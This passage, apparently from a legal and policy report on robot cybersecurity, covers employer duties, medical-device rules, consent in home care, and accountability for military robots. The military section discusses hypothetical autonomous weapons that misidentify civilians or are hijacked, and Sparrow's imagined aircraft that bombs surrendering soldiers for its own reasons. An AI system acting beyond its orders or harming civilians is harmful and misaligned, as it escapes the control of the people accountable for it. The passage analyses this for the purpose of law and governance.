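In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but it enforces general rules, such as those on machine guards and lockout. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, says that the employer must ensure that the integrator has installed a safe system, and that the employer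 is responsible for training and testing.

No OSHA standard requires employers to assess the risk of a cyberattack on a robot. The general duty could still apply, but OSHA would have to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This would be difficult if the flaw was unknown, but much easier if the manufacturer had warned the employer that strangers could move the robot and had supplied a patch.

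OSHA's references deal with more familiar dangers. Its *Robotics* page points employers to a 1984 alert about a robot that pinned a worker against a steel pole, and to a 2021 chapter of OSHA's technical manual that gives inspectors information for evaluating robot systems.

European employers have a broader duty under Directive 89/391/EEC, which requires them to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to the work and to assess risks, including those from the equipment they choose. Hiring outside safety experts doesn't relieve them of this responsibility. The wording is wide enough to cover a robot that an intruder could control, although the Directive dates from 1989 and doesn't mention cyberattacks.

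An employer might argue that an attack was beyond its control. The Directive lets governments limit employers' responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances, and for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care. In a country that has adopted this exception, it might cover an attack through a previously unknown flaw, but almost certainly not one through a remote account that the employer forgot to close.

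EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, wants companies to consider worker safety explicitly when they assess cybersecurity risks. Its *Incorporating occupational safety and health in the assessment of cybersecurity risks* argues that companies neglect injuries and psychological harm when they consider cyberattacks, because they see attacks as an external threat and handle health and safety internally. In many factories, the security team has never seen the robot's risk assessment and the safety officer doesn't know who has remote access. They could start sharing what they know by inspecting the packing line together.

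This is only advice, but national authorities enforce the Directive through their own laws, which may be stricter. Germany has gone further than most with TRBS 1115 Part 1, a 2023 technical rule that explains how employers should protect safety-related controls on work equipment from cyberattacks. Employers that follow the rule can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements, while those that choose another method must achieve at least the same level of safety. A German inspector can therefore ask, before anyone gets hurt, how a factory protects its robots' speed limits from intruders. An American inspector could ask the same question but would have no specific rule to cite if the employer had no answer.

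## Who secures a robot in a hospital or in home care?

A factory can usually protect people by stopping a robot, but stopping one in a hospital may hurt a patient. A manufacturer's security duties depend on whether its robot is legally a medical device. Suppose a hospital operates on patients with a surgical robot, moves linen and meals with a delivery robot, and sends some patients home with a robot that reminds them to take their pills. An attacker might exploit similar flaws in all three, but different laws may apply to each.

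### What makes a robot a medical device

Who secures a robot in a hospital or in home care depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do, not on how much harm it could cause. In US law, a medical device is roughly a product, other than a drug, intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The European Union's definition also covers products intended to monitor a disease or compensate for a disability. A surgical robot clearly qualifies as a medical device, but a delivery robot generally doesn't, even when it is carrying a drug that a patient urgently needs.

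A home-care robot may or may not be a medical device. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that starts conversations with older people and gives them reminders. Its makers present it as a consumer device and do not intend it to detect, diagnose or treat illness. If they advertised it as a way to detect worsening heart failure, it would probably become a medical device, even with the same hardware. A robot that lifts patients out of bed would probably be a medical device in the United States, where regulators classify powered patient lifts as medical devices.

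| Robot | Medical device? | Main US product-security duties | Main EU product-security duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Yes | Section 524B, if the manufacturer needs the regulator's permission to sell it | Medical Device Regulation, plus the AI Act for some AI functions from August 2028 |
| Robot for linen and meals | Generally not | No equivalent federal law | Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act |
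| Home robot for company and reminders | Generally not | No equivalent federal law | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Home robot for monitoring an illness | Generally yes | Section 524B, on the same condition | Medical Device Regulation, and possibly the AI Act |

### Section 524B and the American gap

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to companies that ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a medical device that counts as a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines this as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the definition broadly, so a USB port is enough even if the manufacturer never meant the device to be connected to a network.

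The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide a software bill of materials that lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA counts update servers and connections to hospital networks among those systems. The company must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The section doesn't set a patching deadline in days or a minimum support period.

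These duties apply when a company submits a device to the FDA, so a surgical robot authorised in 2021 comes under section 524B only if the manufacturer later makes a change that needs a new submission. The FDA may still consider cybersecurity when it judges whether an older device is safe. Some low-risk devices don't need a submission.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February. It replaced a version from June 2025, mainly to match a new rule on quality management, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can meet the law in another way. It recommends, for example, that a device require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before carrying out a command that could cause harm if an unauthorised person sent it. On a surgical robot, this could mean that someone in the operating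 theatre must press a button before a remote maintenance session can start.

The FDA can also keep an insecure device off the market. The guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a new threat. If the manufacturer couldn't provide adequate test data, the FDA would probably refuse to clear it. This is a stronger check than most European robots will get, since their manufacturers can assess their own products.

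The rules for surgical robots are still developing. In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft on what it wants to see in applications for them, including information on cybersecurity, wireless links and delays in the robot's response (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The FDA has also made AI and surgical robots priorities for its guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for opinions on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI.

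No federal law equivalent to section 524B requires the manufacturer of an ordinary delivery robot, such as the linen robot, to plan for vulnerabilities or supply patches. California does require connected devices to have reasonable security features, and federal health-privacy law requires hospitals to protect patients' electronic records.

### The TUG robots

In April 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of flaws in the server that controls TUG robots, which Aethon makes for hospitals. An intruder could have put the robots out of service, taken full control of their functions or obtained sensitive information, according to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. The most serious flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CISA knew of no public attack code for any of the flaws.

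The security firm Cynerio had found the flaws the previous December and worked with Aethon through CISA from January, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Aethon fixed them in version 24 of the server software. It also checked every site that used the product, to install the update and make sure a firewall was active.

This was a good response, and considerably faster than SharkNinja's, which took twenty weeks for its vacuums once CISA was involved. It didn't depend on section 524B, which Congress passed eight months later, but it did rely on a manufacturer that was willing to act and knew where its robots were. A hospital that buys delivery robots can reduce this dependence by requiring vulnerability reports, patches and a component list in the contract, much as section 524B does for medical devices.

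### Europe's rules for medical robots

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, includes security in its general safety requirements. Manufacturers must follow the state of the art when developing software, including for information security. They must protect a device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. They must also set out in the instructions the minimum security measures that the hospital's network needs. A notified body normally checks a surgical robot before sale.

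After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor the device and report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if it involves a death. But the Regulation does not set a fixed minimum support period or require a 24-hour warning for every exploited vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act requires both but excludes medical devices. A hospital that buys a linen robot and a surgical robot in 2028 may therefore have a clearer right to security updates for the linen robot.

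The AI Act will also require manufacturers to protect high-risk AI in medical devices against attacks that ordinary security rules may miss, such as tampering with its training data or showing it images designed to mislead it. Unlike machinery, medical devices remain directly subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which the July 2026 amendment postponed to 2 August 2028.

The law firm Cooley explains that AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance won't automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. A tool that predicts when a surgical robot needs servicing might therefore be exempt from the high-risk requirements, while one that guides a needle probably wouldn't be. Because the Act's grace period covers whole product models, a hospital that buys a surgical robot in 2029 should still ask whether its AI meets the new requirements.

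### A flaw announced during an operation

A surgeon is using a robot to remove a tumour from a patient's kidney. The surgeon has clamped the artery that supplies the kidney and has perhaps 25 minutes to cut out the tumour and close the wound before the lack of blood risks lasting damage. The robot's manufacturer then announces that an intruder on a hospital's network could freeze or move the robot's instruments, though it doesn't know of any attacks.

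If the hospital shut the robot down at once, the surgeon would lose control of instruments inside the patient. Staff would have to release them by hand, move the arms away and perhaps continue through a larger cut. Meanwhile the kidney would stay without blood, or might bleed if the clamp had come off. The shutdown would certainly interrupt the operation, whereas an attack in the next 25 minutes is only a possibility.

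The FDA set out a useful principle for this decision in guidance that it issued in 2016 and still relies on: a temporary protection should not add more risk to the device's safety and essential performance than the original vulnerability did. The FDA also notes that companies without data on the likelihood of an attack sometimes assume that it is certain. That assumption is acceptable in robot design, but in the operating theatre it would favour a shutdown every time, even when the shutdown was the greater danger.

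Disconnecting the robot from the network is probably the best immediate step if the robot can work offline. The hospital's security team may not know whether it can, and the surgeon can't be expected to know how the attack works, so the three parties have to make different decisions.

| | During the operation | Before the next patient | In the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Can an intruder reach a robot in use, and is it safe to disconnect one? | Which temporary protection should hospitals use? | How should it fix the flaw and test the fix? |
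| Hospital | Should it disconnect the robot, after calling the theatre? | May staff use the robot, and which operations can wait? | When should it install the patch, and who checks the robot afterwards? |
| Surgeon | Is it safer to continue, pause at a stable point or change to another method? | Does this patient still benefit from robotic surgery, and what should the patient know? | Does the patched robot handle as it did before? |

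In this case, the manufacturer's emergency line might confirm that the robot works normally offline. A technician could then disconnect it from the network while the surgeon finished removing the tumour, restored the blood flow and checked for bleeding. The hospital could postpone the afternoon's planned operations until it confirmed that the robot could stay offline. But if an instrument moved without the surgeon's command, the team should stop the robot at once and use the manual procedure it has practised.

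Disconnecting the robot doesn't work when the surgeon is in another city, because it also cuts off the surgeon's control. Remote surgery therefore needs someone beside the patient who can take over. Kelly reported that the FDA had scheduled a workshop on robots with remote or autonomous functions for 2 and 3 December 2026.

The manufacturer has more time to produce the permanent fix. It must normally tell the FDA about any vulnerability that poses an uncontrolled risk. The agency doesn't intend to enforce that duty if the company knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw, tells customers about it and suggests temporary protection within 30 days, distributes a tested fix within 60 days, and takes part in a group that shares information about such threats. Both deadlines run from the day the company learns of the flaw, so if a researcher had told it on 1 March, they would be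 31 March and 30 April, regardless of when the flaw was announced publicly.

A robot that performs four operations a week would treat about 34 patients in the 60 days before the fix arrived. That is acceptable only if the temporary protection works. The FDA typically doesn't need to review routine security patches before their release, so waiting for approval shouldn't be the main cause of delay. Robots also stay in use after their support ends. The 2026 guidance suggests telling hospitals when that is due to happen, and the hospital then has to decide whether it can keep an unpatched robot offline or must replace it.

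### What published papers reveal about care robots

There is less evidence on how developers of care technology handle such questions outside the operating theatre. Ragusa and colleagues searched three research databases for papers from 2018 to April 2026 on systems that monitor patients remotely or help people live at home, excluding surgical robots. They found 516 records and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, studied 93 systems in detail. Two reviewers screened the papers independently.

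The reviewers looked for ways of governing what a system decides and does, such as human oversight, a way to override it, or auditable records. Data protection alone didn't count. In 24 of the 93 papers (25.8%), they either found no such mechanism or had too little information to tell. Most of the 24 described systems that only analyse data, raise alerts or make recommendations, but the group also included two of the eight systems that could act without immediate human confirmation.

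Many papers therefore leave out information that a hospital would need before using the system. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the systems lacked safeguards, because a prototype may have had a stop button that the paper didn't mention. Ragusa and colleagues also distinguish between unreported and absent safeguards. Similarly, a mention of human oversight doesn't prove that anyone tested it.

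The figure is even weaker evidence about hospitals. Only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained use, and none of those was a robot. The 16 systems with a physical body were all still designs, prototypes or pilots. The review also leaves out any commercial robot that no researcher has written about, and a hospital may have rules on passwords, supervision and repairs that never appear in a research paper. To find out how hospitals secure their robots, someone would have to inspect a sample of them.

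The review suggests that governance will matter more as robots enter care. Nine of the 16 systems with a body could prepare, trigger or carry out an action, compared with 13 of the 77 without one. A nurse has a chance to notice a mistaken alert on a screen, but a robot acting on a mistake may already be moving towards the patient.

### Consent and surveillance at home

A home-care robot may film its owner getting dressed, record arguments with relatives and log when the house is empty. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a robot needs sensors to find its way and a remote carer needs to see whether someone has fallen. A security flaw could give a stranger the same access, as the DJI vacuum case showed. Even if the robot is perfectly secure, people who have a password can use it to watch the owner too much.

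Suppose an 84-year-old woman with early dementia has a robot that reminds her to take her medicines, detects falls and lets her son look through its camera. She might welcome the reminders but object to the camera. With a single "I agree" button, she can't accept one and refuse the other. She also can't refuse freely if the care company will stop helping her unless she accepts everything.

Under European data-protection law, consent must be specific, informed and freely given. A care company may be able to rely on its need to provide care rather than on consent, but that need wouldn't justify using video from a client's bedroom to train the manufacturer's AI model. In the United States, the federal health-privacy law generally covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells a companion robot directly to a family.

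Dementia makes consent harder still. A woman with dementia may agree to a robot in March and by June be frightened by a machine she no longer recognises. A legally authorised representative may then decide for her, but her son doesn't automatically have that authority. The care company should explain the robot again from time to time and treat her distress as a reason to change how it works. Even people who understand a robot may dislike its attention. Ragusa and colleagues note that some ElliQ users may find it intrusive when the robot starts a conversation.

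A patient's consent to a robot's cameras doesn't cover a visiting nurse or, in a care home, a roommate. Illinois lets nursing-home residents install a camera in their room, but a roommate must also consent and can set conditions, such as having the camera pointed away. That condition works for a fixed camera, but a robot that turns and drives around would need a reliable way to keep its cameras off the roommate.

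Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by collecting less data. One system in the review uses a bed sensor and thermal sensing to detect when someone is about to get up, which reveals much less than ordinary video. A physical shutter lets the woman block the camera in a way that an intruder can't undo through software. The robot could also announce each remote visit and keep a list that she can read of who has looked.

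These measures can delay help, because a robot with its shutter closed may miss a fall and leave a person who values privacy on the floor for longer. If she understands that risk, she should be allowed to take it. Her son has no right to watch her bathe, even if constant video would reassure him.

Someone also has to manage the robot's accounts, and a home has no security team. Relatives may share one password, and a carer may still have it months after leaving. The care company should give each person a separate account and close it when they leave. The manufacturer should install security updates automatically, when the robot isn't helping anyone move. The FDA recommends that manufacturers write security instructions that patients and carers with little technical knowledge can understand, and test whether users can carry out the tasks left to them. That recommendation applies only to medical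 devices, but a companion robot's owner needs the same help. If a family buys the robot directly, no care company manages it, and a relative may end up managing its security without realizing it.

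## Who answers for a military robot that fails or is hijacked?

When a robot injures a warehouse worker, laws usually bind both the manufacturer and the employer. A civilian injured by an army's robot often has no such laws to rely on, because much of product law excludes defence equipment, and courts give governments and their suppliers considerable protection. Responsibility then depends mainly on the law of armed conflict, military discipline and the contracts armies use to buy weapons.

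Armies already use military robots in combat. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, says that Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position in April 2026 using only uncrewed systems. The report also describes hijacked commercial robots, but no case of an enemy taking over an armed robot and killing people with it.

Suppose an army uses a tracked robot with anti-tank missiles to guard a mountain road. The robot is allowed to fire at armoured vehicles without a human approving each target. It might mistake a combine harvester for an armoured vehicle and kill the farmer, or an enemy soldier might take over the robot through its radio link and fire at a bus full of civilians.

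### Where the civilian rules stop

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exclusion, and the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The missile robot's manufacturer therefore has no duty under these laws to supply security updates for five years or to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours. It has those duties only if the army buying the robot writes them into the contract.

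Because the exclusions cover only products "exclusively" for military use, a robot dog that a company sells to both armies and power stations generally stays under the Cyber Resilience Act. Soldiers may therefore get better-supported software with an ordinary commercial robot than with one designed for them.

The EU's Product Liability Directive has no general exclusion for military products, so a hiker injured by the robot during an exercise in Germany could try to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The farmer's family would first have to find a court with jurisdiction over a death in a foreign war, and then argue about how much safety the public can expect from a missile launcher.

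In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims, but not those that arise from combat in wartime or in a foreign country. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers also can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. (Even the import restriction on foreign robots exempts the government's own purchases.)

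In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued both the government and companies that helped build the ship's automated air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. The United States later paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims under a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

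Contractors also have a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because a helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. If the army approved an unencrypted radio link after a clear warning, the missile robot's manufacturer would probably be protected. If the specifications didn't mention the link, or the manufacturer hid what its testers had found, the defence should fail.

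### State, commander, operator and contractor

International law treats a state's responsibility separately from that of the individuals who serve it, so a state can be responsible for an event even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

| Party | What it answers for | Who can hold it to account | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Breaches of international law by its armed forces | Other states, and sometimes an international court | Victims usually can't claim directly |
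| Commander | Their own orders, and subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished | Military superiors and criminal courts | An honest mistake is rarely a war crime |
| Operator | Their own use of the robot | Military superiors and criminal courts | The operator may have had only seconds, or a misleading screen |
| Contractor | The product it promised, and dangers it concealed | The government, and sometimes civil courts | The government may have approved the weakness |

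The farmer's death would be a war crime only if somebody had the required criminal intent. In 2015 an American aircraft crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building. At least 42 people died. The US military disciplined about 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying the attack was unintentional. So even when no robot is involved, an attack on a misidentified target may not lead to a trial.

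The state might still owe compensation for the farmer if its forces failed to take the precautions the law requires. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the law when its forces take those precautions but still make a reasonable mistake.

The bus is a clearer case. The enemy soldier deliberately killed civilians, which is a war crime, and the soldier's own state is responsible for it. The state that owned the robot is responsible only for its own failures, such as leaving the radio link open. If the hijacker instead belonged to an armed group that no state controlled, there might be no other state to pay compensation.

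### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software can't fill that role.

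The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a robot on a road, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

Testing has to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. For the missile robot, this should mean trying to fool its cameras and jam its radio, as well as driving it past harvesters. Software changes need new tests.

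The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by unauthorised people. Its definition of a failure includes enemy cyberattacks, jamming and false signals. A hijacked robot would therefore count as a failed weapon under American policy, even if every component had worked as designed.

The original 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not to select new targets by themselves if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 text requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else to end it or ask for further instructions. A robot that has lost its radio link can't ask, so it would have to stop. Neither rule is enough against a hijacker, because the link still works and the robot receives what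 look like valid orders.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is an internal policy, so the farmer's family could not sue under it. The department can also rewrite it, although a 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress of changes. Sari still cites the 25 January 2023 version, and no later revision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

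The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Each service will also set up a component of its own (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command is due to be set up in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

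Creating a new command doesn't change the directive, but it could make responsibility clearer if it gave one officer the authority to refuse an insecure robot and to ground a whole fleet after a warning. If the services keep buying the robots, the component commands keep running them, and the new command only coordinates, investigators will have to question one more headquarters to find out who was responsible.

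### Australia's legal reviews

Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes Australia's commitment to review all new means and methods of warfare so that they operate within acceptable "systems of control". The United States also reviews its weapons, but as a matter of policy.

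When Devitt and Copeland wrote, Australia had no AI governance framework for its whole defence organisation. Its defence scientists had published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that was not official policy. Tools in the report, such as a checklist and a risk matrix, could help a project team record who had accepted a known risk.

Legal review happens mostly before a weapon is used. If engineers later find a flaw in the radio link, or an update changes how the robot recognises vehicles, the review may no longer describe the robot in use. The UNODA (2026) page for the Geneva talks describes procurement as the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the machine. An army that wants prompt patches has to write them into the contract at that stage, while it still has leverage over the supplier.

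### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using some autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they worked well. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who could fairly be blamed.

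The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns and makes its own choices, they could not have predicted everything it would do. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow accepts that armies might hold the commander responsible anyway, but he thinks this becomes less fair as the machine's choices depend less on its orders. The machine itself can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer.

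Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children aren't mature enough to be fully responsible. His argument applies only to machines in that middle position, and it is doubtful that the missile robot is one of them. The robot had no reasons of its own for firing at the farmer. It applied a classifier that people had trained, tested and approved for that road.

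If the testers never showed the robot a harvester, or the commander knew that it made mistakes at dusk and used it then, somebody is to blame. Sparrow's argument is stronger if everyone tested carefully and the robot still made an error that nobody could have anticipated. As with the civilian responsibility gap, the state can pay compensation, but that doesn't settle who deserves the blame, which was Sparrow's question.

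The argument hardly applies to the bus, because a human chose the target and intended the deaths. The problem is finding that person and proving what happened. Conn (2025) explains that the parts of an autonomous weapon depend on one another, so an error in one can set off errors in others. As in civilian accidents, missing logs would let each side blame the other.

### The reply from command responsibility

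Some critics reply that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon takes responsibility for the risk. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that responsibility is shared across the chain of command, because superiors decide where a machine operates and what it may do. A commander who doesn't understand the missile robot can also choose not to use it.

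Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander answers for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. A robot can't commit a crime, so if one kills a farmer, the doctrine applies only if a human under the commander's command committed a crime. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the robot was criminal.

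It is easier to hold a commander responsible after the robot's first mistake. A commander who hears that the robot has killed a farmer and sends it back unchanged during the harvest can hardly say that a second death was unforeseeable. Whether this amounts to a war crime depends on how far the court accepts recklessness in place of intent, and courts differ on this. Armed forces can deal with plain carelessness through military discipline.

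In the bus example, command responsibility falls on the hijacker's superiors if they knew of the plan or should have known. It does not fall on the officer who lost the robot, because the hijacker was never under that officer's command. The officer might still face discipline for ignoring an order to install a patch, which is rightly a much less serious charge than murder.

### The reply from human control

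Another answer is to prohibit weapons that would leave nobody responsible. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires such control, and that users' understanding of how a system works is a key part of that control.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines meaningful human control more exactly, by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understood its abilities and their own moral responsibility for it. On this account, having a person operate the system directly isn't enough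 for meaningful human control, and may not be necessary.

Practical limits can provide some of this control. Suppose the missile robot mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones and recognises 95% of armoured vehicles. If 200 civilian vehicles and one armoured vehicle pass each day, the robot will pick out an average of two civilian vehicles and 0.95 armoured ones, so about two-thirds of its targets will be civilian. If the army closes the road and only two civilian vehicles slip through each day, the civilian share falls to about 2%. A court can examine a commander's decision to let the robot fire on the busy road.

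The December 2025 draft from the expert talks in Geneva, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks, along with timely deactivation. It also requires a responsible chain of command, because people can't transfer accountability to machines. But the draft mostly uses "should" for these measures, and a United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the references to control create no new legal standard.

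The hijacking exposes a weakness in the phrase "meaningful human control", because the hijacker was a human in complete control of the robot when the missile hit the bus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account handles this case better than a simple demand for a person in charge, since the robot no longer responded to the reasons of the people who had deployed it. A useful rule would have to say whose control counts, and require the army to notice when it has lost control and to have a way of disabling the robot that the hijacker can't block.

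### Can poor security breach the duty to take precautions?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Those planning an attack must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

There is a good argument that an army can breach these duties by using an insecure robot. If testers have shown that anyone with a common radio can fire the robot's missiles, an army that parks it beside a village exposes the village to an obvious danger. The army could have installed the patch, removed the missiles or chosen another weapon. The August 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, supports a ban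 on using autonomous weapons when the user can't anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. If strangers can aim a robot, its users can't anticipate or limit its effects.

The counterargument is that the rule on choosing weapons concerns a force's own attacks, and the enemy attacked the bus. The duty of constant care is broader because it covers military operations in general. Article 58 also requires a party to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. These provisions seem a better basis for a duty to secure weapons, but they are general, and no international court appears to have applied them to a hijacked robot.

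Whether the army is responsible probably depends on what it knew and what it could have done. It would not normally be careless to miss an unknown flaw that only a foreign intelligence service could find. Ignoring a tested patch for three months would be careless, unless installing it meant withdrawing the robot while the unit was under fire. Even then, the commander might have been able to reduce the risk by switching off remote firing.

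The state alone might also be responsible for a breach. For example, the contractor may have told the procurement office about a flaw, but nobody told the commander. Punishing the commander would be unfair, but the state could still be responsible because it knew of the danger and failed to pass on the warning.

### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a set of possible elements for future rules but left their legal nature open.

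The group's chair told a later meeting that the elements cover human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

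The full conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The experts therefore have two years to write a text without knowing whether it will be a treaty or a statement of good practice.

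In 2019 the parties endorsed non-binding principles, one of which says that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider cybersecurity against hacking and false data, as well as the risk that terrorists might obtain them. The December 2025 draft has no such clause. It says that the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, but a hijacker could provide that intervention. Deactivating the weapon would help only if the hijacker couldn't prevent it.

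The group revised that draft heavily before September, so the adopted elements may include such a clause even though the draft omitted it. The July version that the ICRC reviewed required weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and a state could read reliability to include resistance to attack. According to another automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia regretted that the revised text of 3 September did not address the risks of transferring such weapons or of their diversion into the wrong hands.

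The September report's definition creates a related difficulty because it covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could include a changing network of sensors and computers. In such a network, an intruder could misdirect the missile robot by altering data from a distant camera, without taking over the robot. A security clause covering only the robot would miss this attack, but extending it to every connected device would make it much harder to check. The negotiators could start with the control link, the updates and any data used to select a target.
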